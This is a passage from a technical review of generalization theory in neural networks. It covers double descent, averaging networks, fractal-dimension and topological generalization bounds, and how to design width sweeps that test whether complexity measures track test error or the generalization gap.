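Completely random labels remove that term. The best possible prediction is 10% for every class, with a loss of log 10, or 2.303 nats. A network of any width can produce this prediction by setting its last layer to zero, so the true source always belongs to the model family. At width 14, near the peak, the single networks had an average loss of 8.659 nats and the sampling average had a loss of 2.303. The single networks had fitted the random training labels and assigned high probability to wrong labels on new images. Their average loss corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 5,800 for the correct label.

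This is strong evidence that the single-model cost is large near the peak. If the sampling were exact, the difference of 6.356 nats would be a lower bound on that cost. The evidence that the cost falls again in wide networks is weaker, because the term in the theorem is a worst case over all sources in the family, and a small difference on one source does not show that the term is small. Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate the batch regret or the prior cost. The four terms add up to an upper bound, so they are not shares of the actual loss.

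The sampling is approximate. Doubling the length of the chains, or halving the step size and taking twice as many steps, changed the loss of the average by at most 0.019 nats. The predicted probabilities changed more than this small difference in loss suggests. Cheng and Spiegel say that the checks do not establish that the chains had converged.

Averaging may not fully explain the difference. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged 16 ordinary SGD networks trained on random labels, the peak in cross-entropy shrank but remained. Some of the sampling chains' advantage therefore probably comes from the noise and the prior, which could keep the chains from memorizing the labels as thoroughly as SGD does.

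The result is also weaker for classification error. On random labels, every classifier is wrong 90% of the time on average, however confident its predictions are, so only cross-entropy can show a peak. With 20% noise, averaging the eight chains reduced the peak in classification error but did not clearly remove it. Much of the 6.356 nats is a penalty for overconfidence, which would matter less to someone who only needs the predicted class.

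### What averaging shows about the peak

Several other groups have averaged networks to find the source of the peak. The voting experiment of Nakkiran and colleagues could not separate the effect of label noise from that of the initial weights. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) calculated these effects separately for a model with fixed random features and a trained output layer.

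They split the test error into bias and three kinds of variance, which come from the label noise, the random features and the choice of training examples. With almost no regularization, the variances from the label noise and the random features diverge at the threshold and then fall. The bias and the variance from the choice of examples stay finite and are constant past the threshold, so the second descent comes entirely from the label noise and the random features.

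Averaging K models with different random features divides by K both the variance from the features and the part of the label-noise variance that diverges. With infinitely many models, there is no peak, and test error is constant past the threshold. A single very wide model approaches the same limit because it averages over many random features. The calculation relies on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but it agrees closely with simulations.

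The share of the peak attributed to the random features depends partly on how the variance is decomposed. d'Ascoli and colleagues subtract the sources of variance in a fixed order, so any joint effect of the features and the training examples counts as variance from the features. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, treat the sources symmetrically in a similar model. They also find that bias falls steadily with width, and that variance can diverge at the interpolation threshold even without label noise. The variance result is consistent with the peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues saw with clean labels.

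In neural networks, the effect of averaging on double descent seems to depend on how different the averaged networks are. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, trained ResNet18s of varying width on CIFAR-100, with clean labels and with 20% of the labels reshuffled. Averaging many parameter settings from around a single trained solution reduced the double descent, but it was still clear with the reshuffled labels. Averaging settings from around several independently trained solutions removed it in both classification error and log loss. This is better evidence about classification error than Cheng and Spiegel's sampling chains, and it agrees with their results from averaging 32 or more networks trained with SGD.

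An average of several networks can get worse as the networks widen. d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained five-layer networks on a simplified two-class version of CIFAR-10 and averaged 20 of them at each width. When the weights stayed close to their starting values, the error of the average was roughly flat past the threshold, as in the theory. When the weights moved further, the average did best near the threshold, at the same width where the error of the single networks peaked, and got worse as the networks widened.

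These results are hard to reconcile with any explanation of the peak based on capacity. An average of 32 networks has at least as much capacity as one of them, since 32 identical copies average to the original, yet the peak disappears. This objection doesn't apply to measures computed from a single trained network, such as input sensitivity, but they could be tested in a similar way. If sensitivity reflects whatever causes the peak, then near the threshold the averaged predictions should be much less sensitive than those of the individual networks, and the difference should shrink as the networks get wider.

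## Fractal dimension of the training path

Compression bounds depend on how briefly one can describe a single trained network. A related family of bounds depends on the path SGD takes during training. SGD visits only a tiny part of the space of possible parameter settings, and if its path is simple enough, as measured by a fractal dimension, the generalization gap must stay small all along it. In the width experiment by Tan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, this dimension did not follow the gap.

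### From a dimension to a bound

One way to define the dimension of a shape is by how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover it grows as the balls shrink. Halving the radius doubles the number needed for a line segment, whose dimension is 1, and quadruples the number needed for a filled square, whose dimension is 2. The dimension of a fractal can fall between whole numbers. The Cantor set is what remains of a line segment after repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece. Covering it with balls a third of the radius takes only twice as many, so its dimension is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63, as *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021) notes.

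A network with a million parameters has a training path in a million-dimensional space, but the path itself can have a far lower dimension. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, prove that with probability at least 1 − γ, and for enough training examples,

largest gap along the path ≤ 2B × √[((D + 1) × log²(nL²) + log(7M/γ)) / n].

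Here D is the dimension of the path, n is the number of training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and L limits how fast the loss can change as the parameters move. M limits how strongly the path can depend on the particular training sample. The formula does not include the number of parameters.

With D = 4, n = 50,000 and B = L = 1, the part of the bound that contains D is about 0.22, for a loss between 0 and 1. The bound is not very sensitive to the dimension. Raising D from 4 to 5 increases this part by only about 10%, and doubling it would require a dimension of 19. A large change in the gap therefore requires a very large change in D or a change in the other terms.

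### Estimating the dimension

Birdal and colleagues also supplied a practical way to estimate D, which later papers adopted. In the version that Tan and colleagues used, it has these steps:

1. Train the network until it classifies every training example correctly.
2. Continue for another 5,000 iterations and save the parameters after each one.
3. Draw a random sample of k saved settings and connect them with a minimal spanning tree, the shortest set of straight edges that joins all the points.
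4. Add up the lengths of the edges, and repeat with larger and larger samples.
5. Plot the logarithm of the total length against the logarithm of k, fit a straight line with slope m, and report 1/(1 − m) as the dimension.

The last step works because the spacing between points depends on the dimension. If k points fill a region of dimension D and fixed size, neighbouring points are about k^(−1/D) apart. The tree has about k edges, so its total length grows like k^(1 − 1/D), and m = 1 − 1/D. For example, if the total length is 100 with 1,000 points and 283 with 4,000, four times as many points give 2.83 times the length, so m is 0.75 and the dimension is 4. For points along a straight line, adding more between the ends doesn't lengthen the tree, so m is 0 and the dimension is 1.

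The result is called the persistent homology dimension. Persistent homology is a branch of topology that tracks how a set of points joins up at coarser and coarser scales. Every point starts out separate, and clusters merge until one remains. The scales at which they merge match the edge lengths of the minimal spanning tree.

The method works well on shapes whose dimension is known. For a fractal of dimension log 3/log 2 (about 1.585), Tan and colleagues show an estimate of 1.571 in a 2025 presentation. Jaquette and Schweinhart (2019), in *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology*, found it more accurate than counting balls or boxes directly. Birdal and colleagues simulated random paths in 128-dimensional space, with true dimensions between 1 and 2, and their estimates were close but slightly high. Higher dimensions are harder to estimate, since an error of 0.05 in the slope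 can turn a dimension of 4 into 5 but a dimension of 10 into 20.

### Distance between parameters and distance between losses

Birdal and colleagues measure the tree's edges by Euclidean distance between parameter settings, so their bound needs L. *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions* (Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli, 2023) objects that no such limit holds for neural networks in general. Euclidean distance also has the same weakness as the parameter norm, because it can change when no prediction does.

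Dupuis and colleagues replace it with

distance between two settings = average over the training examples of |loss under the first − loss under the second|.

Two settings with the same loss on every training example are then at distance zero, however different their weights. The rest of the estimate is unchanged, and their bound no longer needs L. But the term for dependence on the training data becomes more complicated, unless one adds an assumption about stability. Computing the loss-based dimension is also slow, because it requires the loss of every saved setting on the training examples. It took most of the computing time in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

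Neither version applies directly to classification error. The error on each example is either 0 or 1, so a finite training set allows only finitely many patterns of errors, and the loss-based dimension is zero. The Euclidean version needs a finite Lipschitz constant L, and none exists because classification error jumps as the parameters change. The theory therefore concerns the gap in a smoother loss, while the classification experiments compare the dimension with the accuracy gap.

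Tan and colleagues checked how stable the estimates are by training for 15,000 further iterations instead of 5,000 and comparing estimates from the first and last 5,000. For the Euclidean dimension, the average difference was below 1%, but the ranking of different runs changed more, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.92. For the loss-based dimension, the average difference reached 7% in one setting, and the rank correlation for AlexNet, an image network, was only 0.14. These runs differed only in their seed, so their true dimensions may have been almost equal. Even so, the loss-based estimate seems too noisy to rank similar AlexNets.

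### Learning rates and batch sizes

The first results appeared to support the theory. Birdal and colleagues trained AlexNets on CIFAR-100 with several learning rates (the size of each training step) and batch sizes (the number of examples in each step). The Kendall rank correlation between dimension and accuracy gap was 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 at three batch sizes. This coefficient is the share of pairs of networks in which the two quantities differ in the same direction, minus the share in which they differ in opposite directions.

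They also added the estimated dimension of the last 50 or so training steps to the loss of a small CIFAR-10 network. Test accuracy improved at most learning rates, and it improved most where ordinary training did badly. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty changes training in many ways, so the improvement may not have come from the lower dimension.

Tan and colleagues repeated the correlation analysis on a larger scale, with six learning rates and six batch sizes. They used ten seeds for the fully connected networks and one for AlexNet. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with the generalization gap. For the housing data, where the networks predict prices, the gap is measured in loss.

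| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Parameter norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, California housing | −0.69 | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.29 |
| 7 layers, California housing | −0.43 | −0.67 | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.90 | −0.93 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.76 | 0.85 | −0.92 | −0.96 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

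The theory predicts that both dimensions correlate positively with the generalization gap. On the housing data both correlations are negative, and the correlation for the loss-based dimension is also negative for AlexNet. On the image data, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts, predicts the gap better than either dimension.

Tan and colleagues emphasize that the parameter norm, one of the simplest measures, correlates more strongly with the gap than either dimension does. The norm's correlations are larger in magnitude, but they are all negative. Networks with larger weights had smaller gaps, which is the opposite of what a complexity measure should show. On the image data, this is probably because a higher learning rate moves the weights further from their starting values and also tends to produce a smaller gap. If so, the norm correlates with the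 gap because it reflects the learning rate, and the same may be true of the dimensions.

These correlations also can't show whether a dimension tracks the generalization gap or test error. The image networks all trained to 100% accuracy, so their accuracy gap was equal to their test error.

### Controlling for the learning rate

To find out how much of the correlation comes from the learning rate, Tan and colleagues fixed the batch size and computed partial correlations. They regressed the dimension and the gap each on the learning rate, then correlated the residuals.

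For the five-layer network on MNIST, the partial correlation for the Euclidean dimension was 0.63 at a batch size of 32. At the five larger batch sizes it was between −0.08 and 0.22 and never statistically significant. For the seven-layer network, the Euclidean dimension still had partial correlations of 0.81 and 0.68 at the two smallest batch sizes. The partial correlation for the loss-based dimension remained significant at all six batch sizes, though it fell from 0.82 to 0.30 as the batches grew. The learning rate therefore explains much but not all of the original correlation on MNIST.

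On the housing data, some strong relationships remained, mostly with the wrong sign. For the loss-based dimension, the partial correlation reached −0.67 in the five-layer network and −0.82 in the seven-layer one.

A second test, which covers relationships of any shape, checks whether the dimension carries information about the gap beyond what the learning rate provides. It compares the real data with versions in which values are shuffled among networks with similar learning rates. For the five-layer network on MNIST, only one of twelve tests was significant at the 5% level, which is close to what chance would produce. Most of the tests on the housing data were significant.

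Tan and colleagues argue from this that the learning rate and batch size cause changes in both the dimension and the gap, with no direct link between the two. The MNIST results are consistent with that, although each test used only about 60 networks and could have missed a weak link. The housing results fit less well, because there the dimension does carry extra information about the gap. However, a higher dimension usually goes with a smaller gap, so these results don't support the theory either.

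### Networks with a bad start

A poor initialization can also produce a large generalization gap. Tan and colleagues first trained networks on randomly relabelled data until they had memorized it, and then trained them on the correct labels. The resulting networks fit the correct labels perfectly but generalize poorly. Learning rate and batch size, the main suspected confounders in the previous experiments, were the same for all of these networks.

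The Spearman correlations between dimension and gap within each group were:

| Network | Dimension | Ordinary start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.32 | −0.42 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Loss-based | 0.26 | −0.73 |
| Five-layer CNN | Euclidean | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| Five-layer CNN | Loss-based | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | Euclidean | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | Loss-based | 0.45 | 0.55 |

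Tan and colleagues conclude that the dimension fails for badly initialized networks, but the evidence is clear only for AlexNet with the loss-based dimension. On MNIST the correlations hardly changed. The Kendall coefficients for AlexNet and MNIST are all multiples of 1/45, as they would be with ten runs per group, although the appendix lists 30 seeds. With ten runs, a Spearman correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and most of those in the table do not.

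Correlations within a group are also an indirect test, because the networks in each group differ only by seed and their gaps may be very similar. A more direct test is whether the badly started networks, which have much larger gaps, also have higher dimensions than the ordinary ones.

### The width experiment

Widening a network is a better way to separate the gap from test error, because narrow networks can't fit their training data. Tan and colleagues trained the five-layer CNN of Nakkiran and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, at a range of widths and with three seeds. They used no momentum or weight decay, and to stay close to the setting of the theory, they left out batch normalization and kept the learning rate at 0.01. Some networks could not reach 100% training accuracy, so Tan and colleagues stopped training after 250,000 iterations (about 640 passes through the data), half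 the number of iterations that Nakkiran and colleagues used for most of their CNNs.

Test accuracy showed double descent, while the accuracy gap was monotonic up to a width multiplier of 16. The Euclidean dimension followed test accuracy rather than the gap. The loss-based dimension was unstable and followed neither.

Tan and colleagues don't say whether the monotonic gap rises or falls with width, but it almost certainly rises. With a width multiplier of 1, this CNN would have about 1,300 parameters for 50,000 images and could memorize very little, so its training and test accuracy would be nearly equal. With a multiplier of 16, it has about 110,000 parameters and can fit far more of the training set, while its test accuracy on 100 classes remains well below 100%, so the gap should be larger.

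If test accuracy and the gap both rise with width, training accuracy must rise too. For example, if test accuracy recovers from 30% to 33% while the gap grows from 50 to 55 points (these numbers are invented), training accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. So if test accuracy starts to recover below a multiplier of 16, while the gap is still growing, the networks there cannot all be fitting their training data. The appendix supports this, since it gives incomplete fitting as the reason for the limit on iterations. The second descent in test error would then start somewhat before the interpolation threshold, if the threshold means zero training error.

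The bounds are about the gap, so a dimension that supports them should have risen steadily over these widths. Instead, the Euclidean dimension changed direction along with test accuracy. In their presentation, Tan and colleagues place the failure at the lower widths. If the dimension follows test accuracy, the failure has to be there, because the gap equals test error past the threshold.

This is evidence against using the dimension as an indicator of the gap, but it does not refute the theorem. An upper bound can hold even when one of its terms moves in the opposite direction from the gap, as long as the other terms compensate.

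The evidence is also fairly thin. It comes from one architecture and one dataset, and the match with test accuracy was judged by eye from averages over the seeds. Tan and colleagues call the finding preliminary. The saved iterations may not be comparable across widths either. The estimate is supposed to begin after the network has settled, but the narrow networks had not reached 100% training accuracy and may still have been improving. A path that heads steadily in one direction has an estimated dimension close to 1, whereas a path that jitters around one spot spreads in many directions and has a higher one. Some of the variation in dimension could therefore reflect how far training had progressed. Reporting training accuracy and average drift at every width would help rule this out.

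### Why the dimension might fail

Tan and colleagues could not find a pattern that explains when the dimension works, but they suggest possible reasons for the failure. The assumptions behind the theorems may not hold for common architectures. Earlier studies trained networks with a narrow range of learning rates and batch sizes, perhaps so that every run would converge, which may have contributed to the positive correlations. A single dimension may also be too crude to describe a path that is rougher in some places than in others.

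Their most interesting suggestion is that another term in the bound matters more than the dimension. In Birdal and colleagues' version, that term is log(7M/γ). M is an upper bound on how many times more likely any combination of training data and path is than it would be if the two were independent. The logarithm of the smallest such M is the total mutual information between the data and the path.

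If the data determined which of a million equally likely paths SGD took, M would be a million and log M about 14, which is negligible when divided by 50,000 examples. But a network that memorizes random labels from ten classes stores log 10, or about 2.3 nats, for each of its n training examples. Log M is then at least 2.3n, and this term alone raises the bound above the largest possible gap, whatever the dimension is. This may also explain the width experiment. As networks widen towards the threshold, they memorize more of their training data, so the information term could grow with the gap while the dimension does not track it.

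Nobody can calculate this term for a real network, and it may be infinite. If it accounts for most of the gap, the theorem still holds, but the dimension is no longer a useful measure, because estimating it alone gives little information about the gap.

### Later topological bounds

According to *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026), most of the bounds in this line of work have the same form. To compute them, one adds the complexity of the path to a term for the path's dependence on the data, divides the sum by the number of examples and takes the square root. Later papers have changed both terms.

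The fractal dimension in the complexity term is zero for any real training run, because the run takes separate steps and its path is a finite set of points. Once the balls covering the path are smaller than the distance between neighbouring points, shrinking them further doesn't increase the number needed. The dimension in the theorem is therefore that of an idealized continuous path, and the estimate from 5,000 points describes how those points spread out over a limited range of scales.

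*Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) avoids this with two quantities that make sense for finite sets. One is the lifetime sum, which in its simplest form is the total edge length of the minimal spanning tree, rather than the rate at which that length grows. The other is positive magnitude, which is roughly the number of points that can be told apart at a given scale. It is based on magnitude, which for two points a distance d apart is 2/(1 + e^(−d)), or about 1.05 at a distance of 0.1 and 1.99 at a distance of 5. Across a range of models and datasets, both quantities had clearly higher rank correlations with generalization than the persistent homology dimensions did.

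The information term has been harder to remove. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (2024) makes the bound for the loss-based dimension shrink faster as the training set grows, but keeps the term. The term also appears in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies topological bounds to image-generating and similar models, and in the main results of *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026). *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-Dependent Rademacher Complexity* (Sachs and colleagues, 2023) avoids it, but uses a complexity term that depends on training runs over many alternative datasets.

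Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace the information term with a stability parameter β. This limits how much the losses along the path can change when one training example is swapped for another. Their bound has the form

expected largest gap along the path ≲ β^(1/3) × (1 + average of √(log C)),

where C is a complexity such as the lifetime sum. Unlike mutual information, β can be estimated by retraining on slightly altered data. If changing one example barely affects the path, even a complicated path gives a small bound.

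Tuci and colleagues estimated β for an image transformer and a graph network, and obtained bounds of about 48 to 105 percentage points where the largest actual gaps were about 5 to 13 points. These bounds are respectable for their kind, but they are little evidence about topology, because they come from a cruder formula that contains no lifetime sum or magnitude. The team used this formula, which needs only β and the number of iterations, to avoid estimating L. They also acknowledge that their estimate of β is optimistic, because it covers only 500 held-out examples rather than all possible ones. A proven value would be much less useful. For smooth convex losses, their theory gives a β of order T²/n for T iterations and n examples, which is about 500, ignoring constants, for 5,000 iterations and 50,000 examples.

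The new bound holds only on average over training sets, and it covers Euclidean distances but not the loss-based ones. In a separate experiment, Tuci and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training examples. They found that the lifetime sum correlated with the gap, though less strongly for larger training sets. They did not vary width. Only Tan and colleagues appear to have done so in this line of work, and their experiment covered only the two fractal dimensions.

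Lifetime sums would need some care in such a test because they depend on scale. If every distance along the path doubles, the lifetime sum also doubles, while the dimension stays the same. A wider network has more parameters, so the Euclidean distances grow even if each parameter moves only as far as it would in a narrower network. The lifetime sum could therefore keep rising with width past the interpolation threshold, even though the gap falls there.

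## What evidence a claim of a matching pattern needs

The fractal dimensions ranked some networks correctly when the learning rate varied, but they did not follow the generalization gap when the width varied. Whether a complexity measure seems to work therefore depends on which networks researchers compare and how they score the match. The usual tests leave out most of the networks that could show whether a measure follows test error or the gap.

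### The large-scale method

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues introduced the method that later large comparisons build on. They picked seven training settings, including width, depth, learning rate and batch size, and gave each three values. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which made 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repetitions and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000.

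Their basic score is Kendall's rank correlation between the measure and the gap, but a single correlation over all the networks can mislead. Suppose a measure ranks networks of different depths perfectly and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would score 0.362 in their experiment, despite containing no information about the other six settings. They therefore also calculate the correlation within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, average over the groups for that setting, and then average over all seven settings. On this score the depth-only measure drops to 0.11.

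Jiang and colleagues' third score, conditional mutual information, is meant to detect correlations that come from a common cause. If a higher learning rate lowers both a measure and the gap, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. For each pair of networks, they record which one has the higher measure and which has the larger gap. They then calculate how much knowing the first helps predict the second when the values of up to two settings are already known, and keep the lowest result over all choices of those settings. The parameter count scores zero. But the score doesn't show whether a higher measure goes with a larger or a smaller gap. A measure based on the largest stretching factor of each layer scored 0.036, more than the path norm's 0.024, even though it usually ranked networks in the wrong order.

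This third score does not work in an experiment that varies only width, because once both widths in a pair are known, only the differences between seeds remain. To use the score, an experimenter would have to vary something else as well.

The study also contains little evidence about double descent. Its networks had 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer, and nearly all of them had training accuracy above 99%. Jiang and colleagues trained to a fixed loss and discarded the few networks that could not reach it. This was reasonable, because after a fixed number of steps some networks fit their data more closely than others, and the training loss alone then predicts the generalization gap. But the same rule would exclude every network too narrow to fit its data, which is where test error and the gap differ. The gap changed so little among the widths they used that even the true gap, with random noise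 of 2 percentage points added, ranked the widths with a correlation of only 0.36.

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, with ten seeds per setting. They dropped pairs whose generalization gaps differed by no more than the noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons. They also object to averaging results across comparisons, because it hides failures. Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison that it got wrong for every combination of seeds. They note that because all their networks had zero training error, predicting the gap was the same as predicting test error.

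### The 2026 re-evaluation

*Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (Nakai, Fadhloun et al., 2026) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 training configurations. IID (independent and identically distributed) here means that training and test examples come from the same source. The tests covered that case and others, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images and two collections of images from several domains.

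No measure predicted the accuracy gap reliably in every setting. For CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, many sharpness measures correlated positively with the gap, on both ordinary and corrupted test images. For a pretrained network fine-tuned on the other datasets, sharper solutions had smaller gaps. Many measures based on parameter norms and margins had correlations of the wrong sign on both kinds of CIFAR-10 image. Measures of gradient noise and of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy predicted the gap weakly on ordinary test images but better on corrupted ones.

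The study adds almost nothing on width, because only one of its architectures came in different widths, and it had only two. Two widths are too few to show a peak in the gap. The reversal for sharpness is more relevant to double descent, since it means that a correlation can change sign between training regimes and still be strong. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and does not establish causes.

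### Rank correlation on a double descent curve

Rank correlation can mislead even when the sweep covers the right widths. The six invented networks in the opening section form 15 pairs. Test error and the gap put seven of these pairs in the same order and eight in opposite orders, so their correlation is (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A measure that ranked the networks perfectly by the gap would therefore have almost no rank correlation with test error. For the three networks with zero training error, the gap equals test error and the correlation is 1, so a sweep confined to large models cannot show which of the two a measure tracks.

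The same figures give these correlations for two trivial measures:

| Ranking by | Correlation with test error, all six widths | Correlation with the gap, all six widths | Correlation with either, three widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1 | −0.07 | 1 |
| Generalization gap | −0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| Width | −0.60 | 0.47 | −1 |
| Closeness to the threshold width | 0.07 | 0.87 | 1 |

Width correlates reasonably well with the gap, even though width has no peak, because most of the pairs include a network below the threshold. Closeness to the threshold has a much higher correlation, 0.87, and can be calculated from the training errors alone. The range of widths also affects the correlation. Leaving out the narrowest network raises the correlation between test error and the gap from −0.07 to 0.40. A coefficient on its own is therefore poor evidence of a matching pattern, and readers need to see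 the curves.

### Designing the width sweep

A good test plots training error, test error, the gap between them and the complexity measure at the same widths, for the same trained networks. Researchers should locate the critical region in those networks rather than take it from another paper, since a different training recipe can move it. The plots should also show loss and accuracy separately, because a measure can match one and not the other. On completely random labels, for example, Cheng and Spiegel found a peak in cross-entropy where classification error could not have one. With noisy training labels, the gap also depends on whether the test labels are clean or noisy, so researchers need to state which they used.

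The threshold should be based on training error, because parameter counts can be misleading. Singh and colleagues show that redundant features can shift the threshold arbitrarily in linear regression. If every feature appears twice, the model has twice as many parameters but fits the data no better, and the threshold moves from n parameters to 2n. It helps to fix a numerical rule beforehand. For random forests on MNIST, Cheng and Spiegel placed the threshold at the first size with an average squared training loss below 0.0001. A single tree needed almost 2,000 leaves to reach that loss with clean labels, and 10,000, one per training image, to fit random labels.

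Most of the widths should lie close to the threshold, with several more to the left of the lowest point of the U. Cheng and Spiegel's sweep of 13 widths is a reasonable model, with eight widths up to 10, then 14, 20, 32, 48 and 64. But the parameter count of these networks grows roughly with the square of the width, so it doubles between 14 and 20. The gap can peak slightly to the right of test error, and if the two peaks were closer together than that, they would look like one.

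The number of seeds needed depends on how tall the peak is compared with the variation between runs. Suppose test error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, and the peak is 1 point above the neighbouring width. With three seeds per width, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the peak could easily be noise. With eight seeds the standard error is 0.5, and with 16 it is about 0.35. The highest of 13 noisy averages also tends to overstate the true peak. One way to avoid this is to use half of the seeds to find the peak and the other half to measure its height. Resampling the seeds would give a range for the distance between the measure's peak and the peak in each error curve.

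Researchers also need to check that the measure has settled by the end of training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, followed the path norm of a ResNet-50 trained on images of clothing. After the network had fitted its data, the norm declined slowly with SGD but was still climbing with Adam at the same learning rate. If narrow and wide networks reach this stage at different times, the drift alone could produce a trend across widths. Training every network for a fixed number of steps keeps the narrow ones in the experiment, whereas Jiang and colleagues' rule excludes them. Researchers can then control for differences in fit by repeating the comparison at equal training loss for the networks wide enough to reach it.

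Many measures have settings, such as the constant in effective dimensionality or the size of a random perturbation. Someone who tries ten values and reports only the one with the best-looking peak has barely tested the measure. It is better to fix the value on one dataset and use it unchanged on another, or to report the whole range. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) did the latter, measuring sensitivity and curvature over neighbourhoods of several sizes around each training point. Both peaked at the threshold for every size. The training recipe needs similar care. When Zhang and Louis lowered Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm's trend with increasing label corruption reversed, though test error barely changed.

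A measure may also depend on the parameter count through its formula alone. If every parameter moves by 0.01, the Euclidean distance moved is 0.1 in a network with 100 parameters and 1 in a network with 10,000. Dividing by the square root of the parameter count fixes this case, and Nakai and colleagues do so in some of their sharpness measures. Calculating the measure for untrained networks of each width would reveal other such effects. Regressing the measure on the parameter count and keeping the residuals would be a mistake in a width sweep, because width determines the parameter count and a flexible enough fit would remove the peak as well.

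### Moving the threshold

The strongest test moves the interpolation threshold without changing the architectures. Nakkiran and colleagues showed that label noise, data augmentation and extra training examples each move the threshold towards wider networks, and that the peak in test error moves with it. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports the same shift with 10% and 20% label noise.

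Suppose the threshold is at width 10 with clean labels and at width 16 with noisy ones. A measure that depends on how tightly a network fits its data should peak near 10 in the first case and near 16 in the second, while one that depends only on size would give the same curve in both. Some measures can be ruled out without any experiment, including the VC dimension, which ignores the training data. Allerbo and Schön show that feature-similarity complexity does not depend on the sample size when the features are fixed, which rules it out for random-feature models.

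Moving the threshold also helps identify peaks with another cause. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) shows that test error on noisy regression tasks can have two peaks as the number of examples grows. One occurs where the number of examples equals the number of parameters, and the other where it equals the input dimension. Widening the network moves only the peak that depends on the number of parameters.

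Each way of moving the threshold has side effects. Label noise tends to make networks less confident, which changes any measure that depends on the scale of the outputs. It can also change the shape of a measure's curve, not only its position. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022), the spectral norm fell with width on clean labels but rose with width at 40% noise. Augmentation can change the images used to calculate the measure, and changing the number of examples directly affects measures whose formulas include that number. A peak that follows the threshold under two or three of these changes is much harder to attribute to side effects than one that follows it under label noise alone.

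The published examples are encouraging but limited. Demyanenko and colleagues moved the peak in Boolean mean dimension by adding training examples. They averaged over 15 runs and used clean labels, but their model had fixed random features. Gu's master's thesis, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), is a weaker source. It reports that an estimate of the complexity of hidden activations shifted right with more label noise. The estimate began to rise earlier than test error, as expected of a measure that follows the gap.

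Another useful test is to remove the peak in test error, by averaging networks or regularizing them well, and check whether the measure still peaks. If it does, as Boolean mean dimension did in theory under the best regularization, the measure may be a good indicator of the threshold but a bad one of test error.

The amount of computation is manageable for networks of this size. Cheng and Spiegel's 448 main runs and 48 checks took about 145 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Thirteen widths with eight seeds and four versions of the training data would need 416 runs, although some measures take a lot of computation.

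### Circularity, common causes and baselines

Moving the threshold does not rule out circularity. Leave-one-out error and the effective parameter counts that Allerbo and Schön criticize would probably pass this test, because their definitions tie them to test error, the generalization gap or the variance of the predictions. Passing would confirm that the estimates work, but it would not explain why the network generalizes. The check for circularity is to work out mathematically whether the measure would have to follow its target in a simple case, such as linear regression on pure noise.

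A bound can also follow test error because one of its terms is an error rate. Lotfi and colleagues' compression bound adds a complexity term to the training error of the compressed network. When Zhang and Louis increased the number of training examples, this training error grew and tracked the compressed network's test error, but the complexity term stayed almost flat. They did not vary width.

A common cause of changes in both the measure and the generalization gap is harder to rule out. Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from changes in one or two settings, such as width, because the setting may affect the measure and the gap independently. Tan and colleagues used partial correlations to address this for the learning rate. In a width sweep, one can compare seeds at the same width and check whether those with a higher value of the measure also have a larger gap. This works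 best near the interpolation threshold, where runs differ most. Elsewhere, the differences may be too small to detect.

A useful measure should also beat simple baselines such as parameter count, parameter norm and training loss. For a claim about double descent, the hardest baseline to beat is closeness to the interpolation threshold. To beat it, a measure has to predict something about the height of the curve, such as how much larger the generalization gap becomes with 20% label noise than with 10%. Stability is not enough, because Zhang and Louis found parameter counts to be among the most stable measures when they changed the training recipe, even though a parameter count has no peak.

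### From matching shapes to causes

These tests support different conclusions:

| Result | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure and one error curve have the same shape in a single sweep | The measure deserves further testing | Coincidence, or separate effects of width on each |
| The measure's peak moves with the threshold | The measure depends on how tightly the network fits its data | A circular definition or a common cause |
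| A rule fixed in advance predicts the gap at new widths and on new data, and beats the baselines | The measure is useful for prediction | A common cause that is also present in the new settings |
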